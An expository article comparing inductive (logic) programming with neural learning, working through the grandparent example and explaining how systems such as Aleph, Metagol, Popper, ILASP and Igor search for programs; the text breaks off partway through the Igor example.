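# Inductive programming as explainable machine learning, compared with neural learning

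## Learning a program from examples, and learning with a neural network

Inductive programming is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a computer program. A user supplies examples of what the program should do, often only a few, and the system looks for code or logical rules that reproduce them and also handle new cases. Many different programs can fit the same examples, so the system's answer is a guess. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*, from a 2019 research seminar, therefore gives the learned program "the status of a hypothesis".

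Most machine learning today uses neural learning instead. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the formula's outputs match the data. The result is a list of numbers, which can contain billions of entries in current systems. Advocates of inductive programming argue that a program has an advantage over such a list, regardless of which is more accurate, because people can read the program, check it and learn from it.

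Research of this kind began in the 1960s. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Deep Knowledge*, dates the name "inductive programming" to the late 1980s, when it covered two older lines of work. In one, researchers worked on learning functional programs, which compute by evaluating functions, in languages such as Lisp. In the other, they worked on learning logic programs, which are collections of facts and rules from which a computer draws conclusions, in languages such as Prolog. The logic branch, inductive logic programming (ILP), is easier to follow on a small example because its examples, prior knowledge and results share one notation. Ordinary logic programming derives consequences from rules, while ILP starts from observed consequences and finds rules that would produce them. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining and learning legal decisions, quotes the nineteenth-century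 logician W. S. Jevons, who called induction "the inverse operation of deduction".

### The grandparent task

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define an ILP task by three sets. B is the background knowledge, meaning facts and ready-made definitions that the learner may use. E⁺ holds positive examples, statements that should come out true, and E⁻ holds negative examples, statements that should not. The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

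- H and B together entail every example in E⁺ (H is then *complete*), and
- H and B together entail no example in E⁻ (H is then *consistent*).

To entail a statement is to have it as a logical consequence. Real data contain mistakes, so most systems relax the definition and try to cover as many positive and as few negative examples as they can. The user also has to set a language bias, which limits the rules the learner may consider, for example by capping the number of variables in a rule. Without such limits, there would be infinitely many candidate programs.

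The standard teaching example is a family tree. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, used one with 17 people and 21 facts about who is whose father or mother. Four of the facts are

```
father(jake,alice).
mother(alice,ted).
father(ted,bob).
father(bill,megan).
```

A word in front of the brackets names a relation, or *predicate*, and the words inside name the people it holds between, in order: Jake is the father of Alice. These facts are the background knowledge. The relation to learn is grandparent. A positive example might be grandparent(jake,ted), and a negative one grandparent(bill,megan), since Bill is Megan's father. From such input an ILP system can return the following program, in which the name "grandparent" replaces the neutral letter p that Muggleton and colleagues used:

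```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

Each line is a *clause*. The part before the sign :- is the head, or conclusion, and the part after it is the body, or list of conditions. The sign means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Capital letters are variables, which can stand for anyone. The top line means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the father of Y. The other three lines cover the remaining combinations of father and mother, and X is a grandparent of Y if any of the four applies.

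A reader can run the program by hand. To check whether Jake is a grandparent of Ted, the reader substitutes Jake for X and Ted for Y, then looks for a Z. Alice satisfies the father-then-mother clause, because Jake is her father and she is Ted's mother. For Bill and Megan, no Z satisfies any of the clauses. Logic programs normally treat whatever they cannot prove as false, so the program concludes that Bill is not Megan's grandparent. Over the whole tree, the program finds 16 grandparent pairs. The father-then-father clause alone is consistent but incomplete, because it finds only six of them.

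There is a shorter program with the same answers:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
p1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

Here the learner has introduced an auxiliary relation, p1, that was not in the background knowledge. This is *predicate invention*. The two lower clauses define p1 as holding between X and Y if X is the father or mother of Y. Anyone who works through them will see that p1 means "parent", but the system has no access to the English word and leaves a bare label. The learner would not have needed to invent p1 if the user had included a definition of parent in the background knowledge.

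That choice matters more than it may seem. Hernández-Orallo points out that background knowledge has a double effect on difficulty. If a key concept is missing, the learner must invent it, and if the user supplies a great many concepts, the learner must find the few relevant ones among them. By the same account the work of finding a program grows roughly as (|h|·|B|)^|h|, where |h| is the length of the program and |B| the amount of background knowledge. Length sits in the exponent, which is why the method suits short programs built out of well-chosen parts. (How ILP systems carry out the search is the subject of the next section.)

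### The same kind of task for a neural network

A neural learner also starts from examples, but the designer fixes an architecture, the arrangement of units and connections, instead of a language bias. A *loss*, a single number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, replaces the test of completeness and consistency. *Gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replaces the search through candidate programs.

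Family trees were also an early test for neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network on two trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. The data were 104 statements, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer). The twelve relationships included father, aunt and nephew, but not grandparent. Given the first person and the relationship, the network had to name the second person.

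The network had 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships, one unit each. These fed two groups of 6 units, then a layer of 12, then a layer of 6, and finally 24 output units, again one per person. That makes 576 connections, each with its own weight. A unit j adds up the outputs y_i of the units below it, multiplied by the weights on the connections, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

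x_j = Σ_i w_ji y_i,  y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

The loss compares each output y with the desired value d, over all cases c and all output units j:

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_jc − d_jc)²

Back-propagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate, layer by layer from the top down, how much E would change if each weight changed a little. In the simplest version, every weight then moves by Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size. Rumelhart and colleagues added a fraction of the previous step to speed up learning, and ran 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 statements. Hinton (1986) reports the test on the four withheld statements in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, a longer account of the same network. He describes two runs that started from different random weights. One got all four statements right and the other got three.

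The weights were partly readable. By plotting them, Hinton could see that one unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family, though the network had received none of these features explicitly. Reading the weights took extra work after training, and was made easier by a procedure that shrank every weight slightly at each step so that only the useful ones stayed large. It gave hints about single units but no definition of "aunt" that someone could copy out and apply to another family. Hinton noted at the time that scientists would not normally accept a theory made of a very large number of statistical "laws" that needed heavy computation to produce a prediction.

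The 1986 network had a unit for each named person, so it could not answer questions about strangers. Later designs removed that restriction. In *Neural Logic Machines*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the grandparent relation. Their network receives tables of truth values showing, for every ordered pair of people, whether one is the other's father, mother, son or daughter. It applies the same small set of weights to every pair, and it handles "there is some Z" by taking the largest value over all candidates for Z. After training on families of 20, it classified every pair correctly in new families of 20 and in families of 100. A more conventional memory network did worse. With grandparent pairs and all other pairs given equal weight, its accuracy was 84.7% on families of 20 and 63.7% on families of 100. Its unweighted accuracy on families of 100 was higher, at 97.7%, because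 most pairs in a large family are not grandparent and grandchild.

A suitably built network can therefore match the four clauses on this task, and the remaining difference is what the user gets. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ILP methods return rules in an explainable format, whereas their network holds its rules implicitly in its weights. They leave the extraction of readable rules to future work. The two kinds of learner also overlap. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (2022) describes a system that learns grandparent by gradient descent, as a matrix of numbers, and then extracts a logic program with 100% accuracy. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) still uses the task, and reports a network that first learns "parent" and then reuses it to learn "grandparent", much as the shorter program above uses p1.

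### The program as its own explanation

In *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning* (2018), Ute Schmid argued that learned programs make the learned classifier transparent and comprehensible because they are in symbolic form, which people can inspect. On this view, the program is itself the explanation. If someone asks why Jake counts as Ted's grandparent, the answer is the father-then-mother clause and two facts about Alice, because the program used that clause and those facts to reach its conclusion.

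A neural network needs a separate explanation after training. Schmid's example is LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that mattered for a classification. Highlighting can mark several regions at once, but it cannot express how they relate. A rule can state a relation directly, such as the one in Schmid's example of a grave that belongs to the Iron Age "because there is one stone circle within another one".

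Schmid concedes that symbolic methods are inherently brittle and not designed to cope well with noise, that logic is poorly suited to expressing complicated non-linear boundaries between classes, and that neural networks often reach high predictive accuracy. Schmid therefore offers inductive programming as a complement to standard machine learning, and expects hybrids of the two to be promising. Schmid makes a further concession about Flashfill, the Excel feature that learns table manipulations from a user's actions. People who can program may inspect what Flashfill has learned, but everyone else gets transparency by watching what it does to their spreadsheet. This transparency does not depend on the program being readable.

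The argument is weakest where it moves from "people can inspect it" to "people can comprehend it". Hernández-Orallo is more careful here, writing that inductive programming can make it possible to understand a system's knowledge but does not ensure it. Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs, but their summary table rates explainability as "difficult" for statistical learning and only "possible" for ILP. The grandparent program is an easy case, with familiar relations and at most four short clauses, but the reader still has to work out what p1 means.

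### How comprehensibility dropped out of the definition, and came back

Schmid traces machine learning to two traditions. From the 1950s, engineers in signal processing developed statistical methods called pattern recognition, while researchers in artificial intelligence studied learning alongside reasoning, planning and language. The AI researchers turned to logic early. Cropper and Dumančić list John McCarthy's 1959 proposal to use logic in AI, Ranan Banerji's 1964 proposal to use predicate logic as a language for learning, and Ehud Shapiro's 1983 work on inducing Prolog programs. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) presented FOIL, which learns clauses from relational data, and Stephen Muggleton founded ILP as a field in 1991. Back-propagation dates from the same period.

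In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging machine learning by two independent criteria, how accurate its predictions were and how comprehensible what it had learned was to people. His strictest standard required the machine to teach what it had learned to a person, who should then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. Muggleton and colleagues explain that definitions in the 1990s, such as the one in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, kept only accuracy because, unlike comprehensibility, it was easy to measure. They add that this ultimately favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

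That history comes from interested parties. Schmid and Muggleton worked together on the 2018 study and organised the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar with two colleagues, and all three accounts use nearly the same words. The narrowing is easy to believe, but its effect on the field is harder to establish, because Schmid's concessions provide a simpler reason for the success of neural networks. They coped better with noisy data and complicated boundaries, and would have done well on Michie's first axis however many other axes were also used.

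The question returned in the 2010s, as companies and hospitals began to consider deep networks for decisions in which a mistake could hurt someone, and "explainable AI" became a research field. Inductive programming's potential for explainable AI was one of the main themes of the 2019 seminar, and Dagstuhl has since held three more in the series, the latest in December 2025. But advocates had been slow to test their claim. When Muggleton and colleagues published their trials in 2018, thirty years after Michie's proposal, they knew of no earlier documented attempt, even within ILP, to show that a learning system met Michie's teaching standard.

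## How inductive logic programming searches for rules

The grandparent program is short and easy to check, but finding it is harder, because even a small vocabulary allows an enormous number of programs and very few of them fit the examples. ILP systems differ mainly in how they avoid examining the programs that don't fit.

The learner chooses its program H from a *hypothesis space*, the set of programs that the language bias allows. H is complete if H ∪ B ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, where ⊨ means "entails", and consistent if H ∪ B ⊭ e for every e in E⁻. Many programs can satisfy both conditions, so Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, prefer the solution with the fewest literals. A literal is a single statement, such as father(X,Z), in the head or body of a rule. The four-clause grandparent program has 12 literals, and the version with the invented relation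 has 7.

Cropper and Morel also give a formula for the size of the space. With b background relations of at most a arguments each, and v variables, a rule has at most b·vᵃ possible conditions. For the two-argument relations father, mother and parent with three variables, the limit is 3·3² = 27. If the head is fixed as grandparent(A,B), there are 3,303 rules with one to three conditions, and more than five million programs made of two such rules.

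*A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, a family of nine people labelled a to i. The fathers are a, whose children are b and c, and b, whose children are d and e. The mothers are i, whose child is a; c, whose children are f and g; and f, whose child is h. The background knowledge consists of eight facts, one for each parent-child pair.

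The positive examples are the seven grandparent pairs in this family: (i,b), (i,c), (a,d), (a,e), (a,f), (a,g) and (c,h). The eight negative examples are (a,b), (b,c), (c,d), (d,e), (e,f), (f,g), (g,h) and (h,i). The positives include all four combinations of father and mother, so no single rule written in terms of father and mother covers them all.

### Generality between rules

Most ILP systems save work by comparing rules for generality. The usual test is *theta-subsumption*, which Gordon Plotkin introduced around 1970. It treats a clause as a set of literals, with the conditions marked as negated. Clause C₁ subsumes clause C₂ if some substitution θ, a replacement of variables by other terms, turns C₁ into a subset of C₂:

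C₁θ ⊆ C₂

For example, take these two rules:

```
C1:  grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z).
C2:  grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
```

Replacing X with A, Y with B and Z with C turns C1 into part of C2, so C1 subsumes C2. C1 is the more general rule because it implies that every father is a grandparent of everyone. C2 is a *specialisation* of C1.

Because of this ordering, one failed rule can let the learner reject thousands of others without testing them. If a rule fails to cover a positive example, so do all its specialisations, because extra conditions can only make a rule apply to fewer cases. If a rule covers a negative example, so do all its generalisations.

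Entailment would measure generality more accurately than subsumption, but no algorithm can decide in all cases whether one clause entails another. Subsumption is decidable, although checking it can be slow in the worst case. Cropper and Morel note that a clause entails everything it subsumes, but may also entail clauses it does not subsume. A learner that relies on subsumption therefore misses some chances to prune, but it never wrongly discards a rule.

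Older systems used the ordering to move from rule to rule. Top-down systems start with a rule that covers too much and add conditions. Bottom-up systems start with examples and generalise them, for instance by keeping what two examples share and putting a variable wherever they differ. Cropper and Dumančić write that bottom-up search is typically very fast but tends to produce long programs. They describe top-down search as better at finding short and recursive programs, but prone to generating many rules that cover no positive example.

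### Progol and Aleph: the most specific clause

Progol, which Stephen Muggleton published in 1995, combines the two directions. Its successor Aleph follows the same plan and remains one of the most popular ILP systems. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a positive example that the program does not yet cover.
2. Build the *bottom clause*, the most specific rule that explains this example.
3. Search the generalisations of the bottom clause for the one with the best score.
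4. Add that rule to the program, remove the examples it covers, and return to step 1.

Suppose Aleph picks grandparent(c,h). The user's *mode declarations*, a form of language bias, state which relations a rule may use and how. Here they might require that the first person in each condition has already appeared in the rule. Starting from c and h, Aleph can then reach three of the eight facts: mother(c,f), mother(c,g) and mother(f,h). With variables in place of people, the bottom clause is

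```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(X,W), mother(Z,Y).
```

The other five facts are irrelevant to this example, so Aleph leaves them out. It builds its rules from these three conditions, which gives it at most 2³ = 8 sets of conditions to consider, compared with thousands in an unguided search.

The bottom clause comes from a rearrangement that Muggleton called *inverse entailment*. Zhang and colleagues explain that the requirement B ∧ H ⊨ E is equivalent to B ∧ ¬E ⊨ ¬H. Ordinary deduction can derive everything that follows from the background knowledge and the negation of the example. Negating the result gives the bottom clause, and any single rule that explains the example must entail it. Progol searches only the rules that subsume the bottom clause, so it leaves out some candidates.

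By default, Aleph scores a rule as P − N, the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. It starts with the most general rule, which has no conditions, makes everyone a grandparent of everyone, and scores 7 − 8 = −1. Adding mother(X,Z) gives a rule that covers three positives and two negatives, for a score of 1. Adding mother(Z,Y) as well leaves one positive, (c,h), and no negatives, which also scores 1. The two rules tie, but a user who requires rules to cover no negatives gets the second one, which is correct. Three more rounds, one for each remaining combination of father and mother, complete the four-clause program. Scores of this kind also let Aleph tolerate some mislabelled examples.

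Aleph's main weakness is that it builds programs one rule at a time, each from a single example. It cannot guarantee the shortest program and does not invent predicates. Cropper and Dumančić add that it has many settings that strongly affect its results, and that even experts find it hard to choose them well.

### Metagol: templates and invented predicates

Metagol, from 2015, searches for a proof of the examples and reads the program off the proof. Its language bias is a set of *metarules*, which are templates for clauses in which even the names of the relations are variables. Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, lists four:

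| Name | Metarule |
|---|---|
| ident | P(A,B) ← Q(A,B) |
| precon | P(A,B) ← Q(A), R(A,B) |
| postcon | P(A,B) ← Q(A,B), R(B) |
| chain | P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B) |

Suppose Metagol has to prove grandparent(c,h) from the father and mother facts. It first looks for a direct proof in the background knowledge and finds none. It then tries *ident*, which requires a known relation Q that holds between c and h, and there is none. With *chain* it needs some person C such that Q(c,C) and R(C,h). Setting Q to mother gives C = f, and setting R to mother completes the proof. Metagol stores the substitution {P/grandparent, Q/mother, R/mother}, which amounts to the clause

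```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
```

Continuing this way would again produce four clauses, but Metagol limits the number of clauses and raises the limit one step at a time. At limit d it may use up to d clauses and up to d − 1 new relation names that have no meaning yet. It fails at limits of one and two, because two clauses cannot cover all four combinations of father and mother. At three it succeeds, using only one of the two new names available.

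Metagol can now prove grandparent(c,h) differently. It applies *chain* again but sets Q to a new name, grandparent_1. It must then prove grandparent_1(c,C) for some C, which it does with *ident* and the fact mother(c,f). This defines grandparent_1 as true whenever mother is. The remaining step, from f to h, needs no new clause, because R can also be grandparent_1 and f is the mother of h.

Metagol next tries to prove grandparent(a,d). The *chain* clause is already in place, so Metagol has to prove grandparent_1(a,C). The mother clause does not help, because a is a father, so Metagol adds a clause that makes grandparent_1 hold wherever father does. It can then prove both steps, from a to b and from b to d. The result is the three-clause program shown earlier, with the invented relation named grandparent_1 instead of p1.

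This program proves the other five positive examples with no further clauses. Metagol then checks the negative examples, finds that the program entails none of them, and stops. If the program had entailed one, Metagol would have gone back and tried a different proof. On this account, predicate invention results from the limit on the number of clauses. Metagol introduces "parent" because no program of three clauses works without it.

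Older methods required the user to specify each invented relation in advance, including its number of arguments and their types, which Cropper and Dumančić say "rather defeats the point". Metarules remove this requirement, but the user must choose which ones to include, and little theory exists on how to do so. Grandparent cannot be learned without *chain*, but including every metarule that might help makes the search slow.

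### How fast the space grows

The cost of a larger search has a simple upper bound. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019), as its proof runs, counts the ways to fill in the templates. A metarule with at most j conditions has at most j + 1 relation names to fill in: one in the head and one in each condition. With p names available, there are at most p^(j+1) ways to do it. With m metarules there are at most m·p^(j+1) clauses, and a program of n clauses makes that choice n times. The number of programs is therefore at most

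(m·p^(j+1))ⁿ = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

The four metarules above have at most two conditions each. With two names, grandparent and parent, this gives m = 4, j = 2 and p = 2, so the bound is 32ⁿ.

| Clauses in the program (n) | Programs, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |

The true figures are slightly lower because *ident* has only two names to fill in. Each additional clause multiplies the space by 32, so at ten clauses the bound is about 10¹⁵. More background knowledge also enlarges the space. With 20 names instead of two, the bound for four clauses rises from about a million to about 10¹⁸.

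In practice, this growth limits most learned programs to a few clauses. It also means that removing irrelevant relations can greatly reduce the search space. Cropper shows that keeping only a fraction r of the relation names multiplies the bound by r^((j+1)n), so halving the names makes the bound for four-clause programs 4,096 times smaller. Cropper's system Forgetgol applies this to a learner that adds every program it learns to its background knowledge and eventually has too many relations to choose from. Over more than 10,000 tasks, Forgetgol did better when it dropped some relations than when it kept them all. Types also reduce the search space. *Refinement Type Directed Search for Meta-Interpretive-Learning of Higher-Order Logic Programs* (2021) considers metarules with two conditions and relations labelled by the kinds of object they accept. If at most a fraction t of the relations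 can fit any given slot once another is filled, the size of the space is multiplied by at most t^(3n).

Predicate invention shortens the program, which lowers n, but the new names raise p. For the family above, p is 3 (grandparent, father and mother), and the bound for four clauses without invention is about 136 million. With Metagol's two extra names, p is 5 and the bound for three clauses is 125 million, so the two effects nearly cancel on this task. Invention helps more when a program can use the new relation many times.

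The number of examples needed grows much more slowly than the space. For an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the same analysis gives a sufficient number of examples

s ≥ (1/ε) · (n ln m + (j+1) n ln p + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two-name task needs about 65 examples for a one-clause program and about 169 for a four-clause program. The four-clause space is 32,768 times larger but needs only about 2.6 times as many examples. Search time usually limits ILP more than data does. The guarantee also holds only if the space contains a correct program, so it fails if the user shrinks the space enough to exclude every correct program.

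### Popper: generate, test, constrain

Metagol does not record which combinations of clauses have failed, so it may try the same combination again at the next limit, and sometimes more than once at the same limit. Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced, records every failure as a constraint on the rest of the search. They named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses.

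Popper repeats three stages. It generates a program that satisfies all constraints so far, tests the program on the examples, and, if the program fails, derives new constraints from the failure. What it can rule out depends on the test result:

| Positive examples covered | No negative covered | Some negative covered |
|---|---|---|
| All | Solution found | Generalisations |
| Some | Specialisations | Specialisations and generalisations |
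| None | Specialisations, and larger programs that contain them | All of these |

The grandparent task illustrates this loop. To keep the example short, the background knowledge also includes a definition of parent that covers both fathers and mothers. The order in which programs of equal size are tested depends on the solver, and a full run would test more candidates than the four below.

**A rule that is too specific.** Popper starts with the smallest programs, which have two literals. One of them is

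```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The rule whose only condition is mother(A,B) covers no examples, positive or negative. Adding conditions cannot make it cover any, so Popper discards every specialisation of it. This removes the 26 pairs that include mother(A,B) from the 351 possible pairs of the 27 conditions. In a program whose rules do not call one another, removing a rule that covers no positive example leaves a shorter program that works just as well. Popper therefore also discards every program of this kind that contains the mother(A,B) rule or a specialisation of it.

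**A rule that is too general.** Another program of two literals is

```
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C).
```

This makes every parent a grandparent of everyone. It covers all seven positive examples, but also four negative ones: (a,b), (b,c), (c,d) and (f,g). Adding more rules to the program can only make more statements true, so Popper discards every program that contains this rule unchanged. It keeps the specialisations, and the right answer is among them. (A user could also have excluded this rule in advance, by requiring that every variable in the head appear in the body.)

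**A rule that covers only part of the concept.** With three literals, Popper might try

```
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

This rule covers the four positive examples in which a is the grandfather, and it covers no negative examples. It misses (i,b), (i,c) and (c,h), where the grandparent is a woman. Popper discards single-rule programs that add conditions to this rule. It keeps programs that add a second rule, because a matching rule for mothers would cover the missed examples.

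The father-then-father rule also survives, although it covers even fewer cases and, since fathers are parents, must fail as well. Theta-subsumption compares only the symbols in the two rules, and the symbol parent does not occur in father-then-father, so Popper would have to test that rule separately.

**The solution.** A further program with three literals is

```
grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
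```

This program covers all seven positive examples and no negative ones, and Popper returns it. Most of the programs that the constraints ruled out were longer, so on such a small task the search would have ended before reaching them anyway, but ruling out programs matters when the answer is longer.

Popper generates programs with answer set programming (ASP), a logic language in which the user describes what a solution must look like and a solver finds every match, called an *answer set*. Each answer set encodes one candidate program, and each constraint eliminates answer sets. Popper tests the candidates in Prolog, which can handle lists and numbers that most ASP solvers cannot. Cropper and Morel prove that Popper returns a smallest solution if one exists in the search space, provided that every candidate program terminates. This holds because Popper tries programs in order of size and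 its constraints never remove a smallest solution.

The bookkeeping could take more time than it saves, so Cropper and Morel compared Popper with a version that only excludes the exact program that has just failed. In one experiment, the systems had one minute to learn which n buttons a player must press to win, from 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The solution was a single rule with n conditions. The version without learned constraints could learn rules with up to three conditions when there were 20 buttons, and only one condition when there were 200. Popper managed ten conditions, the most they tried, in both cases. In another experiment, a robot on a grid had to learn to move up to the top row, and Popper was on average about 40 times faster than the version without learned constraints. These comparisons are convincing because the two versions differ in only one respect.

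The comparisons with other systems are harder to interpret. Cropper and Morel warn against concluding from them that one system is better than another, since each has its own biases and settings. On the button task, Metagol learned rules with up to four conditions with 20 buttons and three with 200, but long rules suit it badly because its templates have at most two conditions, so it has to chain several clauses to express one. Aleph was faster than Popper when there were 20 buttons and the rule had more than eight conditions. On the smallest robot grid, ten by ten, Metagol took one second and Popper nine, but Metagol almost always ran out of time on grids larger than 20 by 20.

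A follow-up, *Learning logic programs by explaining their failures* (2021), describes a way to find the part of a failed program that caused the failure. A constraint derived from a smaller part excludes more programs, because more programs contain that part.

### Recursion and the preference for short programs

A program is recursive if it uses a relation in that relation's own definition. The standard family example is "ancestor":

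```
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), ancestor(C,B).
```

The upper rule is the base case, and the lower one extends it by a generation, so together they cover every depth. Without recursion, a learner would need a separate rule for parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and so on, usually with examples of each, and the result would still fail one generation beyond the last rule. Recursion is one reason ILP systems can sometimes learn a general program from a handful of examples, or even from one.

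Progol and Aleph have trouble learning recursive programs because they learn each rule from its own example. They need one example of the base case and another of the recursive step, and a user with only a few examples may not have both. Metagol and Popper search over whole programs, so they can find the two rules together. Metagol builds recursive rules from a template, P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), P(C,B), in which the relation in the head reappears in the body. Popper has built-in constraints that exclude recursive programs without a base case, and it stops any test that runs too long.

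Most of these systems prefer short programs, though they measure length differently. Metagol counts clauses, while Popper counts literals. Searching in order of size makes this preference easy to implement. The preference also helps avoid programs with one rule for each example, which would fit the data perfectly but couldn't predict new examples.

The usual justification for preferring simpler programs is Occam's razor, but Cropper and Dumančić report an objection by Pedro Domingos, who distinguishes two versions of it. In the first, which few people dispute, the simpler of two programs that predict new cases equally well is preferable because simplicity is useful in itself. ILP systems generally follow the second, in which the simpler of two programs that fit the *training* examples equally well should predict new cases better. This is provably false as a general law, but it often works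 in practice when the user has chosen background knowledge that makes the right concept short. For example, grandparent has a short definition once parent is available.

Short programs can also be slow. To find a duplicate in a list, Metagol learns two rules that compare each element with all those after it, which takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. A variant called Metaopt, which minimises running time, learns a longer program that sorts the list and then compares neighbours, so the program's running time grows only as n log n, where n is the list's length.

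### ILASP and other answer-set learners

Popper uses ASP to help it learn Prolog-style programs. Another family of systems uses the ASP solver for more of the learning. The simplest of them, ASPAL, generates every rule that the language bias allows, gives each rule an on-off switch, and uses the solver to find the smallest set of rules to switch on that makes every positive example true and no negative example true.

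In an example from Cropper and Dumančić, Alice and Betty are birds. Alice can fly, Betty can swim, and only Betty is a penguin. The language bias allows four rules: a penguin is any bird, a bird that cannot fly, a bird that cannot swim, or a bird that can do neither. The solver selects the rule for birds that cannot fly. Precomputing every rule is feasible with four rules, but not with the roughly 10¹⁶ that Cropper and Morel give for their larger button task.

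ILASP, which Mark Law and colleagues introduced in 2014, builds on this idea and learns answer set programs themselves. These can express things that the family rules cannot, including free choices, prohibitions, and defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins", where a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. ILASP has learned the rules of Sudoku and the definition of a Hamiltonian graph, one with a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. A later version, ILASP3, works in a loop that resembles Popper's. It selects the best set of rules it can find, looks for an example that this set gets wrong, works out why, and adds a constraint that only programs covering that example satisfy. Cropper, Dumančić, Evans and Muggleton (2021), in a separate review also titled *Inductive logic programming at 30*, note that ILASP3 turns an uncovered example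 into a constraint, whereas Popper turns a failed program into one.

ILASP3 still lists all candidate rules before it starts, so it struggles with long rules. On the button task it reached four conditions with 20 buttons and one with 200. Most ASP solvers also have to replace every variable with every possible value before they begin. That is harmless for nine people and impossible for many tasks with lists: writing out every ordering of the 128 ASCII characters would take 128! facts. Where the domain is small and the rules need exceptions or choices, ILASP can learn programs that are outside the reach of Metagol and the original Popper. (A further system, ∂ILP, replaces the solver with gradient descent.)

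### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

The original Popper could not invent predicates and had to generate each solution whole. Without a definition of parent, it would have had to search programs of up to 12 literals to find the grandparent program. Later versions support predicate invention and add a stage to the loop. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes the current sequence as generate, test, combine and constrain. When a program covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, Popper saves it as "promising", and a solver looks for the best combination of saved programs. On the grandparent task, Popper can find the four three-literal rules separately and then join them. This avoids much of the extra search for programs with many independent rules. It helps less with recursive programs, because their rules do not work separately.

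*Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) presents a method for reducing the hypothesis space before the search begins. The method analyses the background knowledge to identify rules that Popper can skip, and other ILP systems could use the result in the same way. The paper also mentions Popper variants that learn from noisy data and that learn higher-order programs, in which one relation can be an argument of another. A higher-order relation such as *map*, which applies an operation to every element of a list, can replace several recursive rules and so lower n in the bound.

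*Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (2025) extends answer-set learning to possibilistic programs, whose rules have degrees of certainty. Its prototype outperformed ILASP at learning ordinary programs, which lack such degrees, from complete answer sets. The underlying problem remains at least NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Popper, or a loop like it, has also been applied in other fields. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026) presents FORCE, which uses a similar cycle of generating, testing and pruning to find invariants, properties that stay true however a system runs. Its formulas are in full first-order logic, which is more expressive than the if-then rules of a logic program. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn an ordered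 sequence of reusable rules from demonstrations of a robot task, described as positions of objects. These rules then restrict what the robot's planner may do. The method needs a separate step to translate each state into logical facts.

*Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses Popper to check a language model's reasoning, whereas other researchers have language models propose the rules. Popper learns facts of the form compose(r₁, r₂, r₃), meaning that relation r₁ followed by relation r₂ amounts to relation r₃. For example, a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The learned facts form a table in which a program can look up each step of the model's argument. This is a modest use of the search because the table contains no variables or recursion, but that simplicity also makes each entry easy for a person to verify.

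## Functional programs, programming by example and evolved formulas

Besides ILP, inductive programming includes systems that return recursive functions, text-editing programs for spreadsheets, libraries of reusable functions, or equations. Like ILP systems, they have too large a search space, but they deal with it in different ways, which affects what the user reads.

### Igor: finding the recursive call in the examples

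Popper and Metagol build candidate programs and check them, whereas an analytical system starts from the examples. It rewrites each example as a calculation, then looks for a pattern that repeats across the calculations. Summers developed this method for Lisp in 1977, and Kitzelmann and Schmid extended it in *Inductive Synthesis of Functional Programs* (2006), in a system now known as Igor1.

One of their test functions returns the last element of a list. Lists come apart in only one way: *head* gives the first element and *tail* gives everything after it. Each output therefore has exactly one description in terms of its input x:

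| Input x | Output | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| [a] | a | head(x) |
| [a,b] | b | head(tail(x)) |
| [a,b,c] | c | head(tail(tail(x))) |
| [a,b,c,d] | d | head(tail(tail(tail(x)))) |

Igor1 merges these calculations into one expression. They all begin with *head*, so the expression does too. After that they differ, and Igor1 adds tests that tell the inputs apart by length:

```
head(if(empty(tail(x)),             x,
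     if(empty(tail(tail(x))),       tail(x),
     if(empty(tail(tail(tail(x)))), tail(tail(x)),
     Ω))))
```

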